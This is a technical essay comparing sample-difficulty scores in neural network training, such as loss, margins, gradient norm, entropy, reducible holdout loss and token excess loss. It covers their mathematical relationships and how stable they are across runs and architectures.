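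Class imbalance and label noise cause the most trouble when they occur together. According to *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021), networks learn the head classes first and tend to mistake tail samples for head samples, so a tail sample's loss is a poor indicator of whether its label is wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels for Long-tailed Data via Optimal Transport* (2024) notes that correctly labelled tail samples can have the same losses as mislabelled head samples, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. Subtracting a class average has a similar effect. But the losses within a tail class are also close together, and subtracting the same amount from each doesn't spread them out.

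### What the relative scores add to the list

Relative loss is the difference between a sample's loss and the average loss of its class, both of which are also on the ten-item list. It gives no new information to the small network that Zhou and colleagues train on these characteristics, because the network's first layer can compute the difference from the other two items with weights of 1 and −1.

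The list contains the sample's margin but not the average margin of its class. Relative margin lets the network recover that average by subtracting relative margin from margin.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on long-tailed and noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, leaving out one characteristic at a time, and report that it worked best with all ten. Relative loss can't add information, because it is the difference between two values the network already receives. Supplying the difference directly may make the small network easier to train, or the measured benefit may be no larger than the variation between runs. The redundancy doesn't matter to a person ranking samples by a single score, since relative loss ranks them differently from either of its parts.

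### Reducible holdout loss

A class average gives every sample in the class the same baseline, while a reference model gives each sample its own, which is the loss on that sample of another model that has not trained on it. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) derives a score that uses this kind of baseline by working out which sample, if trained on, would most reduce the loss on a holdout set (data set aside from training).

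Answering directly would mean training on each candidate and measuring the holdout loss every time. Bayes' rule avoids this. For an ideal Bayesian model, a sample reveals exactly as much about the holdout labels as the holdout set reveals about the sample's label. So instead of training on the sample and checking the holdout set, we can train on the holdout set and check the sample. The reduction in holdout loss, summed over the holdout set, equals

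loss of the sample under the current model − its loss under a model that has also seen the holdout set

Mindermann and colleagues simplify this in three steps. They use ordinary training instead of Bayesian inference. They replace the second model with one that has seen only the holdout set, so they need to compute its losses only once. Then they make that model small. Its loss on a sample is the irreducible loss, and the score is

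reducible holdout loss = current loss − irreducible loss

The table shows four typical cases, with illustrative reference losses.

| Sample | Current loss | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| Not yet learned, correct label | 3.912 | 0.700 | 3.212 |
| Unlike most of the holdout set | 3.912 | 3.000 | 0.912 |
| Wrong label | 3.912 | 4.200 | −0.288 |

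The last three have the same loss as sample D, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. A reference model that has never seen a mislabelled photograph can't predict the wrong label, so its loss is also high, and subtracting it cancels most of the score. The result can be negative because the reference model is often weaker than the model in training.

The simplifications change how the score ranks samples. On handwritten digits with 10% wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues compared each version with a close approximation of the ideal score, computed from five networks that they retrained to convergence after every step. The rank correlation was 0.75 for a single retrained network and 0.76 for one that took a single training step per batch. It fell to 0.63 when they trained the reference model only on the holdout set, and to 0.51 when they also made that model smaller. Part of the drop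 occurs because each version trains on different samples, so the networks drift apart, but the practical score is still only a rough version of the derived one.

It still works much better than either of its parts. At each step, the model trained on the top tenth of a large random batch, ranked by some score. The table gives final accuracy, with 10% uniform label noise added to the CIFAR datasets. Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing photographs from the web, many already mislabeled.

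| Score used to select samples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Highest loss | 28% | 4% | 65% |
| Lowest irreducible loss | 62% | 43% | 48% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% | 60% | 72% |

Selecting the samples with the highest loss mostly picks mislabeled ones. Selecting those with low irreducible loss avoids mislabeled samples but keeps returning to samples the network has already learned.

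Seedat and colleagues class the evidence from Mindermann and colleagues on mislabelled and rare samples as qualitative. That seems a little harsh, since Mindermann and colleagues measured how many of the selected samples had corrupted labels. The description is fair in one respect, because a low share of wrong labels among the selected samples doesn't show how many of all the wrong labels the score would find.

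Subtracting the reference model's loss can also remove samples that someone may want to keep. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 with all the images from 20 classes and 6% of the images from the others. Selecting by loss gave more images from the rare classes than random selection did, and selecting by reducible loss gave somewhat fewer. The reference model has seen few examples of a rare class, so its loss there is high, as it is for a wrong label. Selecting fewer rare-class images is appropriate if the test data has the same imbalance, but not if all classes matter equally. In that case, Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on unbiased data.

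### What the reference model costs

Training the reference model can take little compute. For Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues trained one on 10% of the data, for 37 times fewer steps than each main model. It reached only 62% accuracy, yet they reused it for 40 training runs with five architectures. When they had no spare data, they split the training set in half, trained a small model on each half and used each model to score the other half.

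A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a full training step, so scoring ten candidates for each one kept takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on that one. Extra machines can score candidates in parallel, which is why the paper counts training steps. On Clothing-1M, selecting by reducible loss reached the best accuracy of random selection in about 18 times fewer steps, averaged over architectures. For one architecture, the paper also counts all computation, including the reference model's training, and reports a 2.7-fold saving.

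Later comparisons differ on which computation to count, so a reported speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. *No Train No Gain* (2023) leaves out training the reference model and scoring the dataset with it, because many runs can share that work, but its main results count the selection of each batch. *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (2025) includes the time to fit the reference model. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) counts a forward pass of every candidate through both models.

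### Excess loss of single tokens

In Rho-1, Lin and colleagues apply the subtraction to single tokens of text:

excess loss = token's loss under the model in training − its loss under the reference model

*Not All Tokens Are What You Need* (Lin et al., 2024) ranks the tokens in each batch by excess loss, which is the loss under the model in training minus the loss under a reference model. It trains on the top 60% for a model with 1.1 billion weights and the top 70% for one with 7 billion. The model still reads every token as context, but only the selected ones contribute to the loss. Suppose an arbitrary serial number has a loss of 3.9 under the model in training and 3.8 under the reference model, while a step in a calculation has losses of 0.9 and 0.3. The serial number has an excess loss of 0.1 and the calculation step 0.6, so the calculation step ranks higher even though its loss is much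 lower.

This reference model has a different role from the one in reducible holdout loss. Lin and colleagues trained it on 0.5 billion tokens of selected mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models, rather than on a random sample of the training data. A token therefore has a high excess loss if it is predictable to a model trained on good mathematics. Subtracting the reference model's loss removes unpredictable tokens and predictable tokens that are unrelated to mathematics.

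After training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, the smaller model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematical tasks, against 21.6% for the same model trained on every token. The larger one reached 66.2%, against 55.8%. Much of this gain probably comes from the chosen text used to train the reference model. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages instead, and selected tokens by that model's loss and entropy, the average on six tasks rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%. The scoring rule changed too, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gain fell a lot, from 16.5 points to 3.3. The reported 40% saving in training tokens is based only on the selected tokens, and the model still runs a forward pass on the rest.

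### Successors without a separate reference model

Several later methods try to avoid training a second model. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) puts holdout examples into the model's prompt and then measures its loss on the candidate. The method relies on evidence that examples in a prompt can affect a model much as training on them would. It also brings the score closer to the original derivation, because this baseline loss comes from the current model and changes as training proceeds. However, the model has to process the holdout examples along with the candidates.

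*ESLM* (2025) selects tokens by their own loss or entropy, without subtracting a reference model's loss, on the grounds that reference models need a lot of compute and may not generalise well. It treats rare and ambiguous tokens as especially informative. Some of them are, but the rule cannot distinguish between tokens the model could learn to predict and tokens that nothing in the text makes predictable.

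*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares selection rules for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.2-3B. One rule, *ssToken* (2025), was designed to be more practical and flexible than selection with a reference model. "General" is the average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The last column is the average of "General" and the score on MATH, a test of competition problems.

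| Tokens used for fine-tuning | General | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.52% | 0.62% | 23.07% |
| All | 40.76% | 16.66% | 28.71% |
| Random selection | 45.29% | 11.27% | 28.28% |
| Excess loss | 44.91% | 14.67% | 29.79% |
| ssToken | 44.82% | 13.89% | 29.36% |

Training on fewer tokens protects the model's general abilities even if the tokens are random. Excess loss adds 3.4 points on MATH over random selection, but does worse there than training on every token. Its average is about one point higher than that of full fine-tuning, with standard deviations of about 0.3. LLMLingua-2, a prompt-shortening tool, did slightly better at 30.01%, while the newer TokenSeek, at 28.17%, did no better than random selection. Excess loss is therefore a respectable baseline for fine-tuning, but its gains are far smaller than in Rho-1's pretraining experiments.

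### Batch rank and a sample's own earlier loss

A sample's loss can also be ranked against the other losses in its batch, which requires neither classes nor a second model. Losses fall during training, so a fixed threshold of 1.0 might select half of the samples at first and almost none later, whereas "the top tenth of the batch" always selects the same number. However, the rank depends on which other samples are in the batch. Sample B has the third-highest loss in a batch with A, C and D, but the highest in a batch with three samples like A. Selecting by rank also gives no protection against wrong labels. The "highest loss" row in the accuracy table above used this kind of selection and ended at 4% on noisy CIFAR-100.

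Comparing a sample's loss with its own earlier loss separates samples that have the same loss now. If two samples have a loss of 0.9, and an epoch ago one had a loss of 2.5 and the other 0.9, their changes are −1.6 and 0. Researchers disagree about what a fall means. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) defines a sample's learnability as the steady fall of its loss, and favours learnable samples. *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (Cheng, Li and Bian, 2025) instead lowers the weight of a sample whose loss keeps falling, because the model already fits it well.

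The change in a sample's loss between two epochs is also noisier than either loss, since it contains the random variation of both. In language-model pretraining, getting an earlier loss usually requires also scoring the text with an older checkpoint.

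## Where the formulas must agree and where they can differ

The loss, the margins, the gradient norm and the entropy all come from the same softmax output, so we can work out algebraically how much their rankings can differ. Below, "gradient norm" means the Euclidean norm of the logit gradient, and q = 1 − p_y is the total probability the network gives to the wrong classes.

### Two classes

With two classes, the single rival has probability q, and p_y fixes every score:

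loss = −ln p_y

softmax margin = 2p_y − 1

logit margin = ln(p_y / q)

gradient norm = √2 · q

With two classes, the loss and the gradient norm fall and both margins rise as p_y rises, so all four rank any set of samples identically, whatever the network or the data. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on a universal difficulty measure, list prediction-based, gradient-based and margin-based measures as separate families. But they develop their theory mainly for two classes, where the three families give the same ranking if the gradient is taken with respect to the logits.

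Entropy also depends only on p_y here, but it stays the same when the two classes swap places:

| p_y | Loss | Softmax margin | Gradient norm | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.80 | 0.141 | 0.469 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.20 | 0.566 | 0.971 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | −0.20 | 0.849 | 0.971 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | −0.80 | 1.273 | 0.469 |

With two classes, entropy ranks correctly classified samples in the same order as the other scores. It ranks misclassified samples in exactly the reverse order, so the worst error is ranked easiest. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) points out that three label-free scores used in active learning (least confidence, margin sampling and entropy) also behave identically in this case, and implements only least confidence.

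These scores rank samples the same way at any single moment, but their averages over epochs can rank them differently. The softmax margin and the gradient norm are linear in p_y, so their averages still give the same ranking. The loss and the logit margin are nonlinear, and averaging them can change the order. In the earlier two-epoch example, the sample with p_y values of 0.99 and 0.02 is harder by average loss than the sample with 0.50 in both epochs, but slightly easier by average softmax margin, gradient norm or logit margin.

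The agreement also doesn't extend to the norm of the gradient with respect to all the weights. With two classes, this norm is q times the length of ψ_1 − ψ_2, the difference between the gradients of the two logits, and that length varies from sample to sample.

### Three or more classes

With K classes, p_y no longer fixes the other scores, because the network can divide q among the rivals in many ways. The strongest rival has at most q, when it takes everything, and at least q/(K − 1), when all rivals share equally. This gives

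2p_y − 1 ≤ softmax margin ≤ p_y − q/(K − 1)

For the gradient norm, let w_j = p_j / q be rival j's share of the wrong probability. The logit gradient has the entry −q for the labelled class and q · w_j for each rival, so

gradient norm = q · √(1 + the sum of the squared shares)

The squared shares add up to 1 when one rival takes everything and to 1/(K − 1) when all rivals are equal. Therefore

q · √(K/(K − 1)) ≤ gradient norm ≤ q · √2

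*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) bounds the last-layer gradient norm of any one sample by √2 times the largest possible feature length, and uses this bound in its privacy guarantee.

Entropy splits in a similar way. Let h(q) be the entropy of a two-class output (p_y, q). The full entropy is h(q) plus q times the entropy of the shares, so

h(q) ≤ entropy ≤ h(q) + q · log2(K − 1)

In a 1,000-class problem, the entropy must lie between 0.14 and 0.34 bits if p_y is 0.98, but it can be anywhere from 0.14 to 9.9 bits if p_y is 0.02. A low loss therefore implies a low entropy, while a high loss barely constrains the entropy.

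Here are the scores of the four samples together:

| Sample | Loss | Softmax margin | Logit margin | Gradient norm | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.105 | 0.85 | 2.89 | 0.122 | 0.569 |
| B (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.799 | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.745 | 1.234 |
| C (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.916 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.735 | 1.571 |
| D (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | 3.912 | −0.95 | −3.88 | 1.379 | 0.222 |
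| Hardest to easiest | D, C, B, A | D, B, C, A | D, B, C, A | D, B, C, A | C, B, A, D |

B and C swap places because B's probability on the wrong classes is concentrated on one class, while C's is split evenly. The gradient norm is 1.354q for B and 1.225q for C, a difference just large enough to outweigh C's larger q (0.60 against 0.55).

The margin and the gradient norm don't respond equally strongly to this concentration. Suppose we keep B's p_y at 0.45 and move probability between its two rivals. While the stronger rival has less than 0.35, the loss, the softmax margin and the gradient norm all rank C as harder. Between 0.35 and about 0.48, the softmax margin ranks B as harder, while the loss and the gradient norm still rank C as harder. Above 0.48, which includes the actual value of 0.50, the gradient norm also ranks B as harder. In this example, then, the gradient norm falls between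 the loss and the margin.

### The soft margin

The loss is itself a margin in disguise. To see this, take the logit margin and replace the largest rival logit with the log-sum-exp of all the rivals, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials:

s = u_y − ln(Σ exp(u_j)), summing over all classes except y

Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It equals the largest logit when the others are far below it, and exceeds it when several are close. For B the rivals' exponentials are 10 and 1, so s = 2.197 − ln 11 = −0.201. The sum Σ exp(u_j − u_y) in the logit form of the loss is exactly exp(−s), which gives

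loss = ln(1 + exp(−s))

This is the two-class loss with s in place of the logit margin. It also follows that s = ln(p_y / q), so loss and soft margin rank samples by difficulty in the same order. The soft margins are 2.20 for A, −0.20 for B, −0.41 for C and −3.89 for D.

The soft margin is never larger than the logit margin m, and it falls short by at most ln(K − 1), when all the rivals are equal. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, prove this while training networks to resist small changes to their inputs. They had found the gradient of the logit margin unstable, because it jumps whenever a different class becomes the strongest rival, and they switched to the soft version. Putting the two extremes into the identity bounds the loss:

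ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m))

Given the logit margins, B's loss can range from 0.747 to 1.170 and C's from 0.560 to 0.916. These ranges overlap, so the margins alone don't determine which loss is larger. C's loss is at the top of its range because its rival classes have equal logits. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) uses the lower bound on the loss, with a separate scale for each class, to prove that cross-entropy bounds a margin-based measure of error from above.

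The same bounds show when the loss alone is enough to tell whether the prediction is correct. If the loss is below ln 2 (0.693), p_y is above one half, so the prediction must be correct. If the loss is above ln K, p_y is below 1/K, so the prediction must be wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be either correct or wrong. With three classes, this range runs from 0.693 to 1.099 and includes both B and C. With 1,000 classes, it extends to 6.908.

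A low loss constrains the other scores too. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the inequality q ≤ loss, which holds for every output. Combined with the bounds above, this gives a gradient norm of at most √2 times the loss and a softmax margin of at least 1 minus twice the loss. A sample with a loss of 0.01 has a gradient norm of at most 0.0141 and a softmax margin of at least 0.98. Nothing similar holds for high losses, because the loss has no upper limit while the other two scores are bounded.

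Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, suggest that the soft margin measures difficulty better than the loss or the gradient norm. Loss functions designed for noisy labels weight samples differently, and the soft margin removes that weighting. Replacing the loss with the soft margin can't change how samples rank at a given point in training, but it can change averages over epochs or weights that depend on the size of the score.

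Soft margins also aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. If an untrained network's logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, Ou and Zhang's approximation gives an average soft margin of about −2.6 with 10 classes and −5.1 with 100.

We can invert the identity to recover the soft margin from a stored loss, s = −ln(exp(loss) − 1). *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) argues that the distance an input can move before the prediction changes grows roughly linearly with the soft margin. This relation is exact for a linear two-class classifier, but for deep networks it is an empirical regularity that can fail for a particular sample because of the network's local slope.

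### Multiplying the logits

The two margins grow with the logits, but the gap between them never exceeds ln(K − 1). Rescaling the logits can therefore change the loss ranking without changing any predictions. Mattei and Loureiro show that multiplying the logits by β is the same as raising each probability to the power β and dividing by the new total, so we can compute the rescaled probabilities from the softmax output alone.

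With β = 3, B's probabilities become 0.091125, 0.125 and 0.000125 before they are divided by their sum. After division, B's p_y falls from 0.45 to 0.421, while C's rises from 0.40 to 0.542.

| Logits multiplied by | Loss of B | Loss of C | Harder by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.799 | 0.916 | C |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.612 | B |

The loss now ranks the four samples D, B, C, A, as the margins do. Larger logits make the strongest rival dominate the log-sum-exp, and the terms for C's two rivals, both below its labelled class, shrink together. Two samples' losses must have the same order as their logit margins once their scaled margins differ by more than ln(K − 1), which is 0.693 for three classes. The logit margins of B and C differ by 0.393, so any β above 1.76 guarantees that the two swap places in the loss ranking, though they already do so at about 1.7.

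As β approaches 0 and the logits shrink, the loss instead ranks samples by the labelled class's logit minus the *average* rival logit, which is 1.05 for B and 0.29 for C.

The ranking by entropy changes at a higher β. At β = 3, C still has higher entropy than B (1.45 bits versus 0.99), but at β = 10 it has lower entropy (0.57 versus 0.82).

Training itself rescales the logits, because the weights grow. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks without bias terms (the constants added at each layer) that already classify every training sample correctly. They prove that further training makes the weights grow without limit and the loss approach zero. But the logits grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time, so the loss ranking would drift towards the margin ranking very slowly in this late phase.

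It is less clear how much rescaling matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that abstain when they are unsure. In their three-class example, rescaling changes two samples' top probabilities from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428, reversing their order. But they find that rescaling rarely changes the ranking in real models.

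*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found a larger effect. It rescaled the logits of ten networks trained with predictive coding, an alternative to the usual training algorithm, and measured how well the softmax confidence margin separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Rescaling removed 66% of the margin's lead over a competing confidence score. This measure of separation depends only on how the samples are ranked, so rescaling must have reordered many of them. Ten runs of one unusual kind of network are weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, but I wouldn't assume that logit scale is harmless without checking.

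### When the choice of score matters

The bounds imply that if one sample's q is at least twice another's, the loss, the softmax margin and the gradient norm all rank the two samples the same way, for any number of classes. The factor of two comes from the softmax margin, since the gradient norm can disagree with the loss only when the two values of q are within a factor of √2.

The three scores can rank two samples differently only if their q values are within a factor of two, so the room for disagreement depends on how widely q varies. Suppose q is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.9 across a partly trained dataset. Only about 19% of pairs are then within a factor of two, and the scores can disagree only on those. At the start of training on 100 classes, q is close to 0.99 for nearly every sample, so almost every pair is within a factor of two. Scores computed very early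 in training are therefore the most sensitive to the choice of formula.

The logit margin is outside this guarantee, and with many classes it can differ greatly from the other measures. In a 1,000-class problem, take one sample with p_y = 0.90 and a single rival at 0.10, and another with p_y = 0.01 and the remaining 0.99 spread evenly over 999 rivals. Their losses are 0.105 and 4.605, but their logit margins are 2.20 and 2.31, so by logit margin the second sample is slightly easier. It is classified correctly, but I doubt anyone would call it well learned. For large label sets, the choice between a softmax margin and a logit margin can matter more than the choice between a softmax margin and the loss.

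How the scores are used also matters. Dropping the hardest tenth of a two-class dataset removes the same samples under all four label-based scores, because they all rank the samples in the same order. Weighting samples in proportion to their scores gives different results. In the two-class table, the sample with p_y = 0.1 would get 2.5 times the weight of the one with p_y = 0.4 under the loss, but 1.5 times under the gradient norm.

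## How closely the scores agree in trained networks

The formulas show which pairs of samples the scores can rank differently, but not how often such pairs occur in trained networks. Measuring this takes many training runs, because even a single score ranks the same samples differently from run to run.

### Ten scores on one network

In the most systematic comparison, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, 40 times on CIFAR-10, for 160 epochs each time. They computed eight scores from each run: average loss, average accuracy, AUM from probabilities, the forgetting score, the epoch after which the network never misclassifies the sample again, GraNd and EL2N at epoch 20, and VoG. They added two ready-made scores from earlier work, one measuring how much an ensemble of networks disagrees about a sample and the other how much a network's output for a sample changes when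 training continues without that sample.

When the scores were averaged over runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. Kwok and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between samples. This combination captured about 85% of the variation and weighted all ten scores almost equally. If every pair of scores were equally correlated, 85% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.83. The forgetting score, VoG and the two ready-made scores accounted for most of the remaining variation.

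Because this baseline is so high, a strong correlation between two difficulty scores is weak evidence of a special connection between them. For example, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that EL2N and a standard memorization score have a rank correlation of 0.78, which is within the range that Kwok and colleagues found for scores with quite different definitions.

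The ten scores don't include softmax entropy. Based on the formulas, it would probably agree with the others late in training on CIFAR-10, when the network makes few confident errors, but much less early in training or on data the network can't fit.

### How much one run can tell

The scores are very noisy, which the averages over 40 runs don't show. Kwok and colleagues ranked the samples by each score averaged over five runs, then compared that ranking with one from five other runs. The median change in a sample's rank was 3 to 10% of the dataset size, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places on CIFAR-10. When they split the samples into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20% were in different halves in the two rankings.

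*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) measured the noise as reliability, the share of the differences between samples that would reappear with a new random seed. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the scores from two separate runs. Using eight seeds, the paper found that the reliability of a single run on CIFAR-10 was 0.55 for EL2N at epoch 10 and 0.79 for dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much p_y fluctuates across epochs. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.58 and 0.84.

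If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The table shows the results of this formula for the CIFAR-10 figures. It also shows an estimate, assuming normally distributed scores, of how many samples would move to the other half of an even split if we repeated the whole procedure with new seeds.

| Runs averaged | EL2N: reliability | EL2N: change sides | Dynamic uncertainty: reliability | Dynamic uncertainty: change sides |
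|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | 0.79 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 25% | 0.88 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.95 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 12% | 0.97 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.99 | 5% |

The five-run estimates fall within the range that Kwok and colleagues measured. The table is also consistent with Paul and colleagues' advice to average over 10 to 20 runs. One run of dynamic uncertainty is about as reliable as three runs of EL2N, although EL2N needs only the first ten epochs of each run.

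Some published stability figures look better than these because they compare one run with an average that includes it. Paul and colleagues report that GraNd from a single network has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average over ten networks. If two separate runs have correlation r, one run's correlation with the ten-run average is √((1 + 9r)/10), so 0.75 implies an r of only about 0.51. Paul and colleagues label these scores as coming from untrained networks, but the Flax bug probably affected them, because the scores beat random selection in the same experiment.

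*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a score that combines a sample's difficulty with the uncertainty of its predictions. At epoch 30, the score from a single run has a correlation of about 0.95 with the five-run average. This implies that scores from two separate runs would have a correlation of about 0.88, which is still much higher than EL2N's.

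### Why hard samples vary most

Kwok and colleagues found that nearly all the scores they measured varied more between runs for hard samples than for easy ones. One likely reason is that the softmax function flattens out for confident predictions. A chance increase of 0.5 in the soft margin raises p_y from 0.90 to 0.94 for sample A, but from 0.40 to 0.52 for sample C.

When the network learns a sample probably matters too, because this largely determines the sample's average loss. If the loss is 2.3 until the network learns the sample and about 0 afterwards, an easy sample learned at epoch 2 in one run and epoch 4 in another has average losses of 0.03 and 0.06 over 160 epochs. A hard sample learned at epochs 60 and 120 has average losses of 0.86 and 1.73.

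Easy samples have scores so close together that a tiny change can move one past thousands of others in the ranking, while hard samples are more spread out. Low variance in a sample's score therefore doesn't guarantee a stable rank. Kwok and colleagues found that every score ranked most samples inconsistently.

AUM was among the least variable scores, which is consistent with Pleiss and colleagues' finding that AUM scores from different networks had a correlation of over 0.98. EL2N and GraNd are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they are computed at a single epoch, chosen so that people can prune the data early.

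### Noise that two scores share

Two scores from the same run share some of that run's noise, which makes them look more similar than they are. In Li and Ni's CIFAR-100 experiment, the errors of EL2N and dynamic uncertainty from the same seed correlated at 0.28. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the measured correlation between two scores by 0.15. Kwok and colleagues saw the same effect in closely related pairs, such as loss and accuracy or GraNd and EL2N, which predicted each other better within a run than across runs.

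Taking the two scores from different seeds removes the shared noise, but the independent noise in each score lowers their correlation. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.64 between EL2N from one seed and dynamic uncertainty from another. The textbook correction divides 0.64 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.64 / √(0.58 × 0.84), or about 0.92. Their more cautious version gives 0.88. Without noise, then, the two scores would rank the samples very similarly.

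The correction needs good estimates of reliability. When Li and Ni applied the textbook version to one CIFAR-100 class at a time, with about 500 samples and two seeds, it gave correlations with an absolute value above 1, which is impossible, for 70 of the 100 classes. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero makes the result unstable.

### Changing the epoch

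*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared six difficulty scores on CIFAR-10. Four were the loss at epoch 10 and the epoch at which a sample is learned for good, each measured on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The other two were versions of the c-score, which measures how well networks predict a sample's label when trained on random subsets that exclude it. All six scores had high rank correlations with one another.

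The loss was also recorded at nine points between epochs 2 and 200. After epoch 180, ResNet-18's training loss no longer correlated with the other scores, as expected once a network fits nearly all its training data.

Scores from very early in training have the opposite problem, because they haven't settled yet. Paul and colleagues cite a result by Toneva and co-workers on the forgetting score, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The ranking after about 25 epochs agreed well with the late one, and it stabilised after 75. The flip-based score of Zhou, Wang and Bilmes is roughly consistent with this, as it was unreliable at epoch 10 and useful by epoch 40.

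The order in which a network sees the data also affects the scores. When Wu and colleagues showed a network the easiest samples first, the resulting difficulty ranking still agreed with those from ordinary training. When they started with the hardest samples, the correlation was significantly lower, because the network learned some hard samples sooner.

### Changing the network

Wu and colleagues also recorded when networks learned each CIFAR-10 photograph, across 142 combinations of architecture and training method. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, learned the photographs in a very similar order, and the order was even more similar within one family of them. Fully connected networks, whose architecture does not account for which pixels are neighbours, learned the photographs in a noticeably different order.

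Kwok and colleagues applied a stricter test, checking whether each photograph's average score differed between two architectures by more than chance. They trained wider, deeper, narrower and shallower versions of ResNet and VGG, 20 times each, and ran a t-test for every photograph. Many differences were significant, and switching between ResNet and VGG had a larger effect than changing the depth of a ResNet. They found the most differences with low-noise scores such as AUM. The photographs whose scores depended most on the architecture were also visibly harder.

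Scores for a few of those photographs are enough to identify a network's architecture. Kwok and colleagues chose the eight most sensitive photographs and fitted a logistic regression to their scores from 20 runs each of VGG-16 and ResNet-20. For most scores, the regression identified the architecture perfectly in 20 further runs. It did less well with eight random photographs, and no better than chance with the eight least sensitive.

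This may seem to conflict with Paul and colleagues' claim that EL2N rankings are a property of the dataset and not of a particular network. They computed EL2N on CIFAR-10 with ten ResNet-18s and with ten VGG-13s, kept the highest-scoring 20 to 60% of samples from each set of scores, and trained new VGG-13s on those samples. Accuracy was the same with either set. Scores from nine runs with different learning rates and weight decays (a penalty on large weights) worked as well as scores from runs with the best settings.

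Both results can be true because selecting half of a dataset requires only a rough ranking. If changing the architecture moves a photograph from the 80th percentile of difficulty to the 90th, a t-test can detect the change, but the photograph stays in the selected half. The claim by Paul and colleagues holds for selecting large groups with similar convolutional networks, but extending it to fully connected networks or to the score of a single photograph would be risky.

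### Averaging several scores

The evidence that combining scores reduces noise is poor. Kwok and colleagues used their first principal component as a combined score and repeated the ranking and splitting tests. This combined score was about as unstable as the average individual score.

They attribute this to the variation outside the first component being independent between scores. That explanation is incomplete, because averaging would reduce independent noise. Noise that the scores share within a run is a more likely cause. If the errors of two equally noisy scores have a correlation of c, averaging the scores leaves a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the noise variance. With c = 0.28, that is 64%, compared with 50% for averaging one score over two separate runs. For pairs as similar as loss and accuracy, c is probably much higher, so averaging them would remove very little noise.

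*Anatomy of a failure* nevertheless averages seven scores: accuracy over training, the forgetting score, AUM, EL2N, VoG, prediction depth (the first layer at which the sample can be classified correctly) and the distance from the sample's features to the nearest class centre. It argues that each score captures a different side of difficulty. Averaging is a reasonable way to guard against the quirks of one formula, but it doesn't address noise between runs. The first component in the CIFAR-10 study weights all scores almost equally, so a plain average of rescaled scores is close to the combination that brought no gain in stability.

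The rescaling method also matters. With the 0-to-1 rescaling in *Anatomy of a failure*, if one sample has a VoG of 50 and all the others lie between 0 and 5, the others end up between 0 and 0.1, and VoG hardly affects their average scores. Averaging ranks avoids this.

If the aim is a stable ranking, averaging over runs is a better use of extra computation than averaging over scores. Averaging over scores may still help someone who has only one run and doesn't know which formula suits the data, as long as the scores aren't near-copies of one another.

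### Segmentation and text

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR photographs, and the scores can disagree on other data. Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Without Labels*, compared AUM, EL2N and the forgetting score with their own measure of how unusual an image is. They left out one segmentation task, labelling every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes-DVPS dataset, because the three scores disagreed.

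One possible reason is that the dataset consists of video frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical and about equally hard, so small differences between formulas can determine their order. Segmentation also requires choosing how to combine the scores of many pixels into one score per image.

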